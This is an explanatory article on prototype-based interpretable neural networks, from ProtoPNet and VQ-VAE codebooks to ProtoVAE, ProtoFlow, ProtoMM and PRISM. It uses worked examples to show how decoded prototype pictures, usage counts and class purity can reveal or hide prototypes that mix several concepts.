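# Prototype-Based Interpretable Models and Prototypes That Stand for Several Concepts

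## What is a prototype, and how does a model use it?

A prototype-based model is a neural network that stores a small set of vectors, called prototypes, measures how close a new input is to each of them, and computes its output from those measurements. Researchers use such models to classify images, to compress speech and pictures, and to let artificial agents signal to one another. They usually build prototype-based classifiers for interpretability, so that a person can look at the prototypes and see why the model gave its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists comparison with prototypes among five ways to build a network whose own structure supplies the explanation.

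The usual alternative is to train a network for accuracy alone and explain its decisions afterwards with a separate method. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) object that this approach may allow several convincing but contradictory explanations of one decision, none of them correct. A prototype model avoids this problem because a person inspects the same comparison that the model computes, although the person may still not understand it.

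### Encoder, latent space, distance and read-out

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the outputs are correct. The input must be a list of numbers, called a vector. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a vector of 784 brightness values.

Comparing two digits directly by those 784 values works badly, because shifting a "7" slightly to the left changes many of the values while the digit stays the same. Prototype models therefore begin with an encoder, a network that turns the input into another, usually much shorter, vector. The space of these encoded inputs is called the latent space. The encoder is trained together with the rest of the model, so inputs with the same correct answer tend to end up near each other in this space, even when their pixels differ a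 lot.

A prototype is a vector of the same length as an encoded input, so it marks a point in the same latent space. To compare the two, the model subtracts one from the other number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The sum is the squared distance, which is zero when the vectors are identical. A final component, the read-out, turns the distances into the model's output, such as a probability for each class.

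In the simplest case, training sets the prototypes freely, like any other adjustable number in the network, so a prototype need not match the encoding of any real example. Li and colleagues point out that "prototype" often has a different meaning in work on learning from very few examples, where it is the average of several encoded examples of a class.

### Prototypes for whole images

Li and colleagues built their first model for handwritten digits. The encoder compresses the 784 pixel values to 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and 15 prototypes lie in the same 40-dimensional space. For every image, the model computes the squared distance from the image's encoding to each prototype. It then multiplies each distance by a separate weight for each digit class and adds up the results within each class to get ten totals. The softmax function converts these totals into probabilities that sum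 to one.

If each class had one prototype, and the distance to that prototype counted only toward that class's score, with a weight of −1, the model would choose the class of the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues let training set the weights instead, because nobody knows in advance how many prototypes a class needs. Three of the 15 prototypes looked like 6s with differently drawn loops, and three looked like 2s.

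The read-out works mostly by elimination. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 towards class 0. The model multiplies this weight by the image's distance from the prototype, so a distant image gets a large penalty that rules out class 0, while an image of a 0 is close by and gets almost no penalty. When the contributions of all 15 prototypes are added up, the correct class normally has the highest score.

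The model reached 99.22 percent accuracy on test images, against 99.23 percent for an ordinary network of similar type, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. Li and colleagues trained a decoder alongside the model to make the prototypes visible. The decoder is a second network that turns a latent vector back into an image.

### Prototypes for parts of images

Whole-image prototypes work well for small, centred digits but less well for photographs, partly because the decoder fails to produce realistic images of natural scenes, and partly because experts tend to identify birds by their parts. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), which compares patches instead of whole images. It became the starting point of a small field. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025)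 gathered 53 papers on part prototypes from leading venues, 42 of them about images.

ProtoPNet's encoder turns a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position corresponds to a patch of the photograph and holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A part prototype is a vector of the same length. The model measures the prototype's distance to the vector at each of the 49 positions and keeps only the closest match. Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes. ProtoPNet has no decoder to turn prototypes back into images. Instead, a training step called projection replaces each learned prototype with the nearest encoded training patch from the same species, so a piece of a real photograph can serve as its picture.

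The model converts distance into similarity with the formula

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch, and ε is a small positive constant. When d is large the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. As d shrinks the similarity climbs, and ever more steeply. Without ε an exact match would mean dividing by zero, as Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, note; with it, the score has a ceiling of log(1/ε).

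A small invented case shows the whole calculation. Suppose there are two classes, cardinal and jay, with one prototype each, and that latent vectors have only two numbers. The cardinal prototype, taken from a red head, is (0.9, 0.2). The jay prototype, taken from a blue wing, is (0.1, 0.8). A new photograph yields three patches:

| Patch | Encoded as | d² to cardinal prototype | d² to jay prototype |
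|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Back | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tail | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The closest patch to the cardinal prototype is the head, with d² = 0.02. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the similarity is log(1.02/0.0201) = 3.93. The closest patch to the jay prototype is the tail, and there the similarity is log(1.20/0.2001) = 1.79. (An exact match would have scored 9.21.)

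At the start of training, Chen and colleagues fix the read-out weight between a prototype and its own class at 1 and the weight to every other class at −0.5, so resemblance to a jay lowers the cardinal total. The cardinal total is 3.93 − 0.90 = 3.03, and the jay total is 1.79 − 1.96 = −0.17. The softmax turns these totals into a probability of about 96 percent for cardinal.

A later stage of training pushes the weights linking each prototype to other classes close to zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it is not that one". With those weights at exactly zero and the others still at 1, the totals are 3.93 and 1.79. The probability falls to about 89 percent, but a person can now read the evidence as a score sheet with only positive entries.

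Real score sheets are similar but longer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a stored head of that species with a similarity of 6.499. The trained weight is 1.180, so the match contributes 7.669 points. A wing match adds 4.950. All the prototypes for the species total 32.736 points, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker, and the model correctly identifies the bird as red-bellied. Across six choices of encoder, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 76.1 to 80.2 percent, compared with 74.6 to 82.3 percent for the same encoders without prototypes.

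### Codebooks

Both classifiers keep a graded measure of how close the input is to every prototype. A codebook model instead replaces the encoder's output with the nearest prototype from a finite set, called the codebook, and passes on only that prototype.

The two vectors from the bird example can serve as a codebook. An input encoded as (0.8, 0.3) is nearest to (0.9, 0.2), so the rest of the model receives (0.9, 0.2). An input encoded as (0.6, 0.4) is also nearest to (0.9, 0.2), so it is replaced by the same vector. The rest of the model cannot distinguish the two inputs, so it matters a lot which inputs share a prototype.

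The best-known version comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their model, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), encodes an input, replaces the encoder outputs with codebook vectors, and trains a decoder to rebuild the input from those vectors alone. During training, codebook vectors move towards the encoder outputs matched to them, while a further loss term keeps the encoder outputs close to their matched vectors. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the aim is for each codebook vector to summarise a cluster of encoder outputs. Such a cluster may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

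Codebook models have spread well beyond images; *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) mentions speech systems and models that combine text with pictures. Most of them assign more than one prototype to each input. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 positions and chose one of 512 vectors for each position. Each photograph becomes 1,024 prototypes, which take up about 42.6 times fewer bits than the original but are too many to expect a person to read through.

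The strict version, in which one prototype replaces the entire input, is more useful for inspection. *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (Peng, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments of this kind on small pictures of clothing. The model draws a vector at random rather than always taking the nearest one. Each increase of one in squared distance makes a vector about 2.7 times less likely to be drawn. A predictor then has to name the garment from the chosen prototype, and a decoder has to redraw it.

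The same arrangement becomes a means of communication when its two halves belong to different agents. The speaker encodes what it observes and selects a codebook entry, and the listener receives that vector and has to act without seeing the observation. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2019) treats an autoencoder this way, with the encoder as speaker and the decoder as listener, though its messages are strings of symbols. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) propose a model whose message is the codebook vector nearest to a slightly noisy encoding of the input. In an earlier design by Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), described in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, the speaker's network scores the rows of a stored table and sends one row, without measuring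 distances. Work on emergent communication, in which agents develop signals by training on a shared task, had mostly used "one-hot" messages, lists of zeros with a single 1, which are all equally far from each other. Because the distances between prototypes can vary, the position of a message can carry some of its meaning.

### Mixed prototypes and ambiguous pictures

A prototype can mislead the person who inspects it because of what the model does or because of what the display shows. Researchers tend to use the word "ambiguous" for both. Elhadri and colleagues, for example, use it for unclear visualisations and for entangled prototypes, even though they list these as separate problems with separate remedies.

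A mixed prototype responds to several distinct concepts, whether or not anyone draws a picture of it. When Peng and colleagues forced their clothing model to use less information, five classes (T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses) ended up on a single prototype. They describe the merged prototypes as more abstract concepts, which seems fair for the first four garments, since "top" covers them all. Dresses fit less well, because Peng and colleagues' own coarse grouping puts them with trousers and bags, not with tops. At least by their labels, then, this prototype combines categories that people would separate. If its picture showed a crisp shirt, a viewer would have no reason to suspect that the prototype also responds to dresses.

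The picture of a prototype is ambiguous when a viewer can read it in several ways, even though the prototype may stand for only one concept in the model. Nauta and colleagues show a ProtoPNet prototype whose picture is a patch of a white pelican. The patch contains the white neck, the orange colour of the beak and the beak's shape, so a viewer cannot tell which of these the prototype stands for. The researchers altered images, observed how the similarity score changed, and concluded that colour hue and beak shape drove the match they examined.

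Showing several pictures of a prototype can also help viewers interpret it. In one example from *This Looks Like Those* (2023), a single picture of a bird prototype suggests red feet, while several pictures together suggest a grey wing and white belly. The extra pictures may correct a viewer's misreading. If a prototype responds to both shirts and dresses, more pictures may reveal this but won't change it.

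The digit model of Li and colleagues contains a prototype that may suffer from both problems. It looks like a 2 when decoded. Its weight is −2.69 towards class 2, but −4.14 towards class 8 and −4.82 towards class 7, so the read-out ties it more closely to two digits that it does not depict. Li and colleagues regard it as shared by the three classes, and they observe that the picture resembles a 7 if the tail is hidden and an 8 if two of the endpoints are joined. Neither the model's weights nor the picture's resemblance to other digits establishes that encoded 7s and 8s actually lie close to this prototype. Establishing that requires checking which inputs land near it.

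## What does a decoded prototype show?

A decoder turns any latent vector of the right length into a picture, even a vector far from the encoding of every real input. The meaning of a decoded prototype therefore depends on where the prototype lies after training and which vectors the decoder was trained on. The classifier of Li and colleagues and the codebook models differ in both respects, so their pictures need to be interpreted differently.

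### How the Li model ties prototypes to data

Li and colleagues train the encoder, decoder, prototypes and read-out together by minimising a sum of four terms. One term penalises wrong classifications. Another is the reconstruction loss: the model encodes a training image, decodes the result, and adds up the squared differences between the pixels of the copy and those of the original. The remaining two terms, R₁ and R₂, control where the prototypes lie:

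R₁ = the average, over all prototypes, of the squared distance to the nearest encoded training image

R₂ = the average, over all training images, of the squared distance from the encoding to the nearest prototype

Each term allows a failure that the other prevents, although their definitions look almost the same. Suppose that latent vectors are single numbers, that four training images encode to 0, 1, 9 and 10, and that the model has three prototypes. With prototypes at 0, 0 and 1, every prototype matches a real encoding, so R₁ is zero. But two of the prototypes are duplicates and none is near 9 or 10, so R₂ is 36.25. With prototypes at 0.5, 9.5 and 50, every image has a prototype close by, so R₂ is only 0.25, but the prototype at 50 is far from all the data, so R₁ is 533.5.

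In the digit experiment, Li and colleagues gave classification loss a weight of 1 and gave reconstruction loss, R₁, and R₂ a weight of 0.05 each. As a shortcut for computing R₁, the program looks for the training image nearest to each prototype in a random batch of 250 at each step, rather than in all 55,000.

R₁ is meant to make the pictures realistic. A continuous decoder turns two vectors that are close enough into similar images, so a prototype next to the encoding of a real car should decode to something like that car. Continuity alone doesn't determine how close the vectors must be. Li and colleagues tested the effect of dropping R₁, R₂ or both, using a dataset of computer-rendered cars where the task is to identify the viewing angle. When R₁ was missing, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images, with or without R₂. When only R₂ was missing, some prototypes resembled each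 other and the set no longer covered the full range of inputs, as in the invented case. Li and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, on one dataset with 11 prototypes, so the test is good evidence that R₁ matters but doesn't measure how much.

The prototypes cost little accuracy on the three datasets they tried:

| Dataset | Training images | Prototypes | Test accuracy | Networks without prototypes |
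|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 55,000 | 15 | 99.22% | 99.23% |
| Rendered cars, 11 angles | 1,859 | 11 | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 60,000 | 15 | 89.95% | 87.6–92.5% |

The car test set has only 154 images, so the gap on the cars is one image. For the clothing, the last column gives a range of published results for networks of similar complexity.

The digit decoder also reproduces ordinary training images well. Its average squared error was 4.22 per image, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

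However, decoded prototypes lose detail. The cars all have the same "average" colour, and the clothes lack stripes and collars. Li and colleagues conclude that, for the network, colour is unimportant in determining the viewing angle, and outline is more useful than fine detail in recognising clothes. That is plausible, but R₂ could also explain the lost detail. It pulls a prototype towards the mean of a group of encodings, because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. If the group contains cars of every colour, the decoded prototype should have a middling colour even if the encoder records each car's colour faithfully.

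### When the picture is exactly an average

In a strict codebook model, which uses one prototype per input, the decoder receives only that prototype. Peng and colleagues' clothing model works this way in its simplest setting.

All inputs that share a prototype then produce the same picture, and training looks for the one picture with the lowest total error across them. Take a single pixel. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be its brightness in the different inputs, let m be the mean of those values, and let c be the brightness that the decoder outputs. The average squared error splits into two parts:

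average of (xᵢ − c)² = average of (xᵢ − m)² + (m − c)²

The decoder cannot change the first part, which is the variance of the inputs. The second part is zero only when c = m. Since the same holds for every pixel, the best possible picture is the pixel-by-pixel average of all the inputs that share the prototype.

Sorting those inputs by class gives a more useful form:

decoded picture = sum over classes of (share of the class × average image of the class)

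The shares are the prototype's class distribution. The average image of a class includes only the members assigned to this prototype, which may be unusual for the class, such as only the long-sleeved shirts.

Suppose that 60 percent of a prototype's inputs are shirts with a brightness of 0.9 at some pixel, and 40 percent are dresses with a brightness of 0.2 at the same pixel. The decoder outputs 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, a grey that appears in neither garment. The average squared error is 0.118, compared with 0.196 if the decoder output the shirt value of 0.9 and 0.294 if it output the dress value of 0.2.

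The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the decoder can give each prototype its own picture. Real decoders only come close to this, and they probably do worst on rarely used prototypes. Peng and colleagues gave their clothing model a codebook of 1,000 vectors. If no input selects a vector, there is no average for the decoder to learn, so the vector's picture is whatever the decoder happens to produce. Their model draws prototypes at random, so each input is weighted in a prototype's average by its probability of drawing that prototype.

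A further condition is that the decoder receives one prototype per input. Peng and colleagues also tried models that join two or four prototypes into one message. In those models, the average corresponds to the combination, so a single prototype has no picture of its own in this sense. The same is true of the VQ-VAE.

### Why the Li model is different

The derivation fails for the Li model. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct real images from their encodings, and no term in the training objective compares a decoded prototype with anything. The decoder can return a different image for each encoding. Its output for a prototype is an indirect result of what it learned from nearby encodings.

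In another invented case, the encoder records only the horizontal position of a vertical stroke. One image has its stroke at position 2, another at position 6, and a prototype lies midway between their encodings, at 4. A decoder that has learned to turn positions into strokes would draw one crisp stroke at 4, where neither image has one. If the two images shared a codebook prototype instead, the decoder would draw two faint strokes, at 2 and at 6. The crisp stroke is more misleading, because the faint ones at least show that something varies.

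Both outcomes occur because, under squared error, the best output for a latent vector is the average of the inputs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. In a codebook model, many inputs lead to the same vector, but in the Li model each vector normally comes from at most one input. If a prototype coincides with no encoding, the averaging rule does not determine its decoded image. So the sharpness of the decoded "2" that the read-out also ties to 7 and 8 does not show whether the prototype is surrounded by a mix of digits or only by 2s.

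### Reading blur and sharpness

A pure prototype can decode to a blurred picture, and a mixed one to a sharp picture, even when the picture is an exact average.

A prototype's inputs could also all be shirts, 60 percent of them pale, with a brightness of 0.9, and 40 percent dark, with a brightness of 0.2. The pixel would again decode to 0.62, with the same leftover error of 0.118, although the prototype's class purity would be 100 percent. We can tell this case from the mixture of shirts and dresses by the inputs' labels, but not by this pixel or its contribution to the loss.

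It is easier to make the opposite error and mistake a mixed prototype for a pure one. If shirts make up 95 percent of the inputs and dresses 5 percent, the pixel decodes to 0.865, where a pure shirt prototype would give 0.9. On a screen with 256 grey levels, the difference is about nine levels, which few viewers would notice, even though the two garments differ strongly at this pixel. But if dresses are rare in the dataset, that 5 percent could include all of them.

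Classes with similar outlines can mix in equal parts and still give a fairly sharp picture, as pullovers and coats might.

### Photographs, and features instead of pixels

Averages of centred images of digits or clothes stay readable because the members of a class overlap pixel by pixel. Photographs don't line up this way, and decoding prototypes of them has worked less well. *AutoProtoNet* (2022) describes a model that learns new classes from a few examples and has a decoder to display each class's prototype. On CIFAR-FS, a collection of small photographs, the decoded prototypes were "generally too blurry" for a person to judge whether the model had learned a class adequately. *AutoProtoNet* attributes part of the problem to the photographs' low resolution.

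For their two photographic datasets, Peng and colleagues first ran every image through ResNet18, a network already trained on a large photo collection, and kept 512 numbers from its second-to-last layer. Their own model encodes these numbers instead of pixels, and its decoder reconstructs them. The averaging result still holds, but the decoded prototype is now a list of 512 averaged features. This list can't be viewed as an image, so Peng and colleagues display the nearest training image instead.

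*Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a model for spotting abnormal images that also places its prototypes in a space learned from ResNet-18 features. Tracing such a prototype back through the model would again produce features. Turning those into a picture would require another decoder, which would add its own errors.

Most part-prototype networks don't use decoders. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) says that ProtoPNet, which shows training patches, is now widely cited as the standard. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet with two later designs. They display a prototype by tracing its similarity score back to an image's pixels, which highlights a region without generating a new image.

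### ProtoVAE: prototypes surrounded by noise

Another approach is to keep the decoder and train it on the region around each prototype. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) does this with a variational autoencoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a centre and a spread that define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in the latent space. The model draws a random vector from this distribution, sends it to the decoder, and compares the same vector with the prototypes using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. Each class has its own five or ten prototypes.

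Two training terms arrange the latent space. The KL term measures how much one distribution differs from another. It draws each image's Gaussian towards Gaussians with a spread of 1 around the prototypes of the image's class, most strongly towards the most similar prototype. This has roughly the same effect as R₁ and R₂, but it also makes encodings overlap, so the decoder receives vectors from all around a prototype during training. The orthonormality term pushes the prototypes of a class in different directions from their common mean, because they might otherwise collapse to one point.

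On handwritten digits, the full model reached 99.4 percent accuracy. Removing only the orthonormality term made the prototypes collapse towards the class centre, and accuracy was 99.2 percent. Removing only the KL term reduced accuracy to 58.8 percent and made the decoded prototypes unreliable. The model without either term still reached 98.9 percent, so the KL term is not essential for accuracy. Removing it alone probably reduces accuracy because the orthonormality term then drives the prototypes away from the data.

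The rule about averages suggests that ProtoVAE's pictures are local averages of similar images. Because of the noise, several similar images can produce the same latent vector, and the best output for that vector is their average. Gautam and colleagues interpret the blur in much this way, as the mean of a subset of the class. The training images nearest to the prototypes fit that interpretation. Those near one prototype of the digit 4 are 4s with an extended bar, and those near a dog prototype are white dogs on darker backgrounds.

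ProtoVAE's decoded prototypes can also be blurry, even though the model by design doesn't mix classes, since only images of a prototype's own class enter its part of the KL term. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a version with three prototypes per class produced pictures so vague that Gautam and colleagues found it hard to guess that the automobile prototypes were cars. With 20 per class, the pictures were sharper and showed cars from more directions. Sharpness also depended on the training settings. On a set of hand-drawn sketches, the cat prototypes gained clear outlines and whiskers when they raised the weight of the reconstruction loss from 0.1 to 100, with the same data and number of prototypes.

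Averaging can also hide features that affect the model. Photographs of house numbers often include neighbouring digits, but ProtoVAE's prototypes show only the digit that gives the class. Gautam and colleagues consider this a more faithful picture of the class. But neighbouring digits that vary between photographs would fade from an average whether or not the encoder responds to them.

ProtoVAE was about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same encoder. It scored 84.6 percent against 83.9 on CIFAR-10, and 92.2 against 92.3 on the house numbers.

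Gautam and colleagues also trained a version to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, with 20 prototypes for each class. It reached 98.2 percent accuracy, but one male prototype looked anomalous. In the latent space, a male prototype lay among the encodings of women. They suspect that it helps the model classify long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represents. The decoded images helped them notice the problem, but they needed the positions of the prototypes and encodings to explain it.

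### ProtoFlow: exact pictures of a distribution

Gautam and colleagues accept that the decoder limits the quality of their pictures, and they suggest normalising flows as one way to improve it. A normalising flow is a network in which every step is reversible, so it can run backwards to compute the image that corresponds to each latent vector, without a separately trained decoder. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) presents ProtoFlow, a classifier built on a normalising flow.

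Each prototype in ProtoFlow is a Gaussian distribution, with a stored vector as its centre and a spread around it. Each class typically has ten prototypes. To classify an image, the model computes how probable the image's encoding is under each class's Gaussians and picks the class with the highest total.

Reversibility removes the approximation error that Carmichael and colleagues criticise in the Li model. The spread also lets a viewer look at random samples from a prototype along with its centre. Carmichael and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a single picture of a blue jay whether the prototype represents the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers. Samples can narrow this down, because the prototype does not specify the features that vary among them.

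The samples also showed that the centres can be misleading. Carmichael and colleagues trained two versions on CIFAR-10, one with a consistency loss, which penalises the model for classifying two altered copies of an image differently. With this loss, the centres gave good-looking pictures, but unrestricted samples from the same prototypes were noise. Without it, the centres were blurry and uninformative, but the samples were convincing images of the right class. The version without the loss encoded real images closer to the centres, which may explain why its samples looked more real.

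This is less surprising in a space with many dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. A random draw from a Gaussian with that many dimensions typically lands about 55 standard deviations from the centre, so almost no sample is near the point that the central picture shows.

For the version with the consistency loss, Carmichael and colleagues obtained cleaner samples by drawing only from a limited region around each centre. A smaller region gives better pictures but less variety, so if a prototype covered a second, less common concept, the samples could miss it.

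ProtoFlow reached 91.54 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it has so far handled only small images. On photographs of 200 bird species, it reached 50.58 percent at 64 by 64 pixels, while ProtoPNet reached 76.42 percent at 224 by 224. Because the resolutions differ, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to reversibility.

Many of ProtoFlow's prototypes were also dispensable. On CIFAR-100, Carmichael and colleagues removed 89.9 percent of them, and accuracy fell only from 69.80 to 69.63 percent. They used the learned prototype weights to choose which ones to remove. Even an exact picture of a prototype does not show its weight, so a person could not tell from the picture that the classifier would be almost as accurate without that prototype.

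## What do usage counts and class distributions add?

A picture of a prototype also doesn't show how often the model uses it or which inputs are nearest to it. An analyst can run a labelled dataset through the encoder, record the nearest prototype for each input, and count the labels for each prototype. This would show whether encoded 7s and 8s lie near the ambiguous "2" in Li and colleagues' digit model.

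### Two charts

The usage distribution, P(z), shows how often the model uses each prototype z, as a share of all inputs. The class distribution, P(y|z), shows what the model uses a given prototype for, as the share of that prototype's inputs that belong to each class y.

A codebook model assigns inputs to prototypes itself, but for a classifier like Li and colleagues', the analyst has to choose a rule, such as counting each input only towards its nearest prototype. In Peng and colleagues' clothing model, which draws prototypes at random, each input counts towards several prototypes in proportion to their probabilities of being drawn.

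Entropy condenses the usage chart into one number, measured in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

If three prototypes receive a half, a quarter and a quarter of the inputs, the entropy H(Z) is 1.5 bits. The effective number of prototypes is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, which is how many equally used prototypes would have the same entropy. A codebook of 1,000 vectors with this usage would also have an effective size of about 2.8, because the other 997 vectors receive no inputs.

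The same formula applied to P(y|z) gives the class entropy of one prototype. Averaging it over prototypes, weighted by usage, gives H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the prototype is known. Class purity is simpler: it is the share of a prototype's inputs that belong to its most common class. (Part purity, for part prototypes, counts labelled body parts instead.)

Purity doesn't measure how inputs outside the most common class are distributed. A prototype whose inputs are 60 percent shirts and 40 percent dresses has the same purity as one whose inputs are 60 percent shirts and 10 percent each of four other garments. Their class entropies are 0.97 and 1.77 bits, or about 2.0 and 3.4 effective classes.

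An analyst needs both charts to answer some questions, such as whether the few dresses assigned to a mostly-shirt prototype are all the dresses in the dataset. If the prototype receives 10 percent of all inputs and 5 percent of those are dresses, its dresses make up 0.5 percent of the dataset. The analyst can compare that figure with the share of dresses overall.

### Three encoders

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of shirts, dresses, boots and bags. Encoder A has two prototypes and assigns shirts and dresses to one, and boots and bags to the other. Encoder B has four prototypes. It assigns each shirt or dress to prototype 1 or 2 with equal probability, and each boot or bag to prototype 3 or 4 in the same way. Encoder C gives each class its own prototype.

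Complexity measures how much information the chosen prototype carries about the input:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the overall uncertainty about which prototype the encoder will choose. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains when the input is known, so it comes from chance alone. A and C involve no chance. In B, the encoder chooses between two prototypes with equal probability when given a particular shirt, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

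| Encoder | Effective prototypes | Entropy of usage | Entropy due to chance | Complexity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| B | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| C | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

Encoders A and B carry the same 1 bit, although B uses twice as many prototypes. B and C have identical usage charts, with four bars at 25 percent, but only C is pure. Anyone who judged the encoders by P(z) alone would wrongly group B with C instead of A.

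Even together, the two charts can fail to show whether an encoder chooses between prototypes at random or by a feature the labels don't cover. Suppose half the items in every class are pale and half are dark, and B's coin is replaced with a rule that sends pale items to prototypes 1 and 3 and dark items to 2 and 4. P(z), every P(y|z) and the 50 percent purity stay the same, but complexity rises to 2 bits because the input now determines the prototype. The encoder has learned a real distinction that is missing from the labels. Encoding the same image several times would tell the two versions apart, because only the coin-tossing encoder would assign it to different prototypes.

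Class purity thus depends on which labels the dataset happens to have. It also favours large codebooks. A model with a separate prototype for each of Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training images would be perfectly pure on those images, but it would have a complexity of 15.9 bits and would not summarise the data.

### Purity and repeatability in body-sensor signals

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals*, measured class purity in a model that learned its prototypes without class labels. The model, ProtoMM, takes an optical pulse signal (PPG) and accelerometer movement data from a smartwatch. Mao and colleagues trained it on 794,872 half-minute segments from 122 people. Each signal has its own encoder, but the two share 10,000 prototypes. Training pushes the model to assign both signals from the same moment, and altered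 copies of either signal, to similar prototypes.

An overall usage chart would show little about the data here, because the model is trained to use all prototypes equally. At each training step, an algorithm called Sinkhorn-Knopp adjusts the target assignments so that every prototype gets an equal share of the batch, which keeps the model from using only a few of them. When Mao and colleagues replaced the algorithm with an ordinary softmax, the model's score for recognising nine activities fell by 30.1 percent.

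To see whether the prototypes match labels, they looked at the segments nearest to each prototype. For accelerometer data from the watch study, with segments labeled stressed or unstressed, they report a purity of 41.95 percent among the three nearest segments, 23.92 percent among the five nearest and 9.21 percent among the ten nearest. Purity here cannot mean the share of the most common label, because that share is always at least 50 percent when there are two classes. It may mean the percentage of prototypes whose nearest segments all have the same label.

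On that reading, if the two labels were equally common, a prototype's nearest segments would all share a label by chance in 25, 6.25 and 0.2 percent of cases, so the prototypes are associated with stress. But about nine in ten prototypes would have both labels among their ten nearest segments. Mao and colleagues call the clustering clear even for stress, which seems too generous.

The scores for telling stationary from moving segments are much higher, at 83.57, 77.65 and 70.13 percent. The classes are probably unequal in size, since a version of the model trained on the pulse signal alone reached 84.8 percent accuracy but only 0.595 on macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight. If the larger class made up 85 percent of the segments, chance agreement would be about 62, 44 and 20 percent. The measured purity would still be well above chance, but by a smaller margin than it appears from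 the raw scores. Neighbouring segments may also come from the same person in the same session, which would raise agreement for reasons unrelated to the label.

Mao and colleagues also split usage by sensor. For each prototype, they subtract its average use by accelerometer signals from its average use by pulse signals, then rescale the differences so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This rescaling makes at least one prototype look fully specific to each sensor, however small the original differences. A small group of prototypes keeps the same preference across three datasets, which is better evidence of specificity than the rescaled scores, but most prototypes do not.

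All these measurements describe one trained model. Another training run, with different random starting values, might produce different prototypes. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for evaluating prototype models, with a consistency criterion that measures how much the prototypes differ between runs. A separate correctness criterion concerns how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, so a model could do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

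Mao and colleagues trained ProtoMM from ten random seeds and drew a two-dimensional map of the prototypes each time. They found the maps nearly identical and concluded that the model learns a real structure in the data. They compared the maps only by eye, so this supports only a similar overall layout. Showing that individual prototypes recur would require matching them between runs and checking whether the matched prototypes attract the same segments.

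### What a prototype adds to a prediction

A class distribution records which inputs occur with a prototype. It doesn't show what the prototype does to the output. In Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Prototype Language Models*, part of that effect is visible in the arithmetic. Their model, PRISM, predicts the next token in a text, meaning the next word or piece of a word. It encodes the text so far as a vector and finds the prototypes most similar to it. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of those prototypes plus a residual, r, for whatever they miss. The last step is linear, so the scores of the candidate tokens split into separate contributions:

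token scores = W r + Σ aᵢ (W pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is an active prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to the encoded text, and W is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores. The product W pᵢ is the prototype's vocabulary signature, a fixed list with one number for each token in the model's vocabulary. An analyst can compute it without any data.

In a PRISM model with 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, the signature of prototype 8630 favours "purpose", "belonging", "ownership", "identity" and "achievement". Its nearest training contexts include a passage about an educational model that aims "to build a sense of" and another about cultivating "a sense of" something in each student. A language model labelled the prototype "psychological concepts" from evidence like this. But both contexts end in "a sense of", so the prototype may respond more to that phrase than to psychology. Contexts about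 psychology without the phrase, and contexts with the phrase on other subjects, would help to show which it responds to more.

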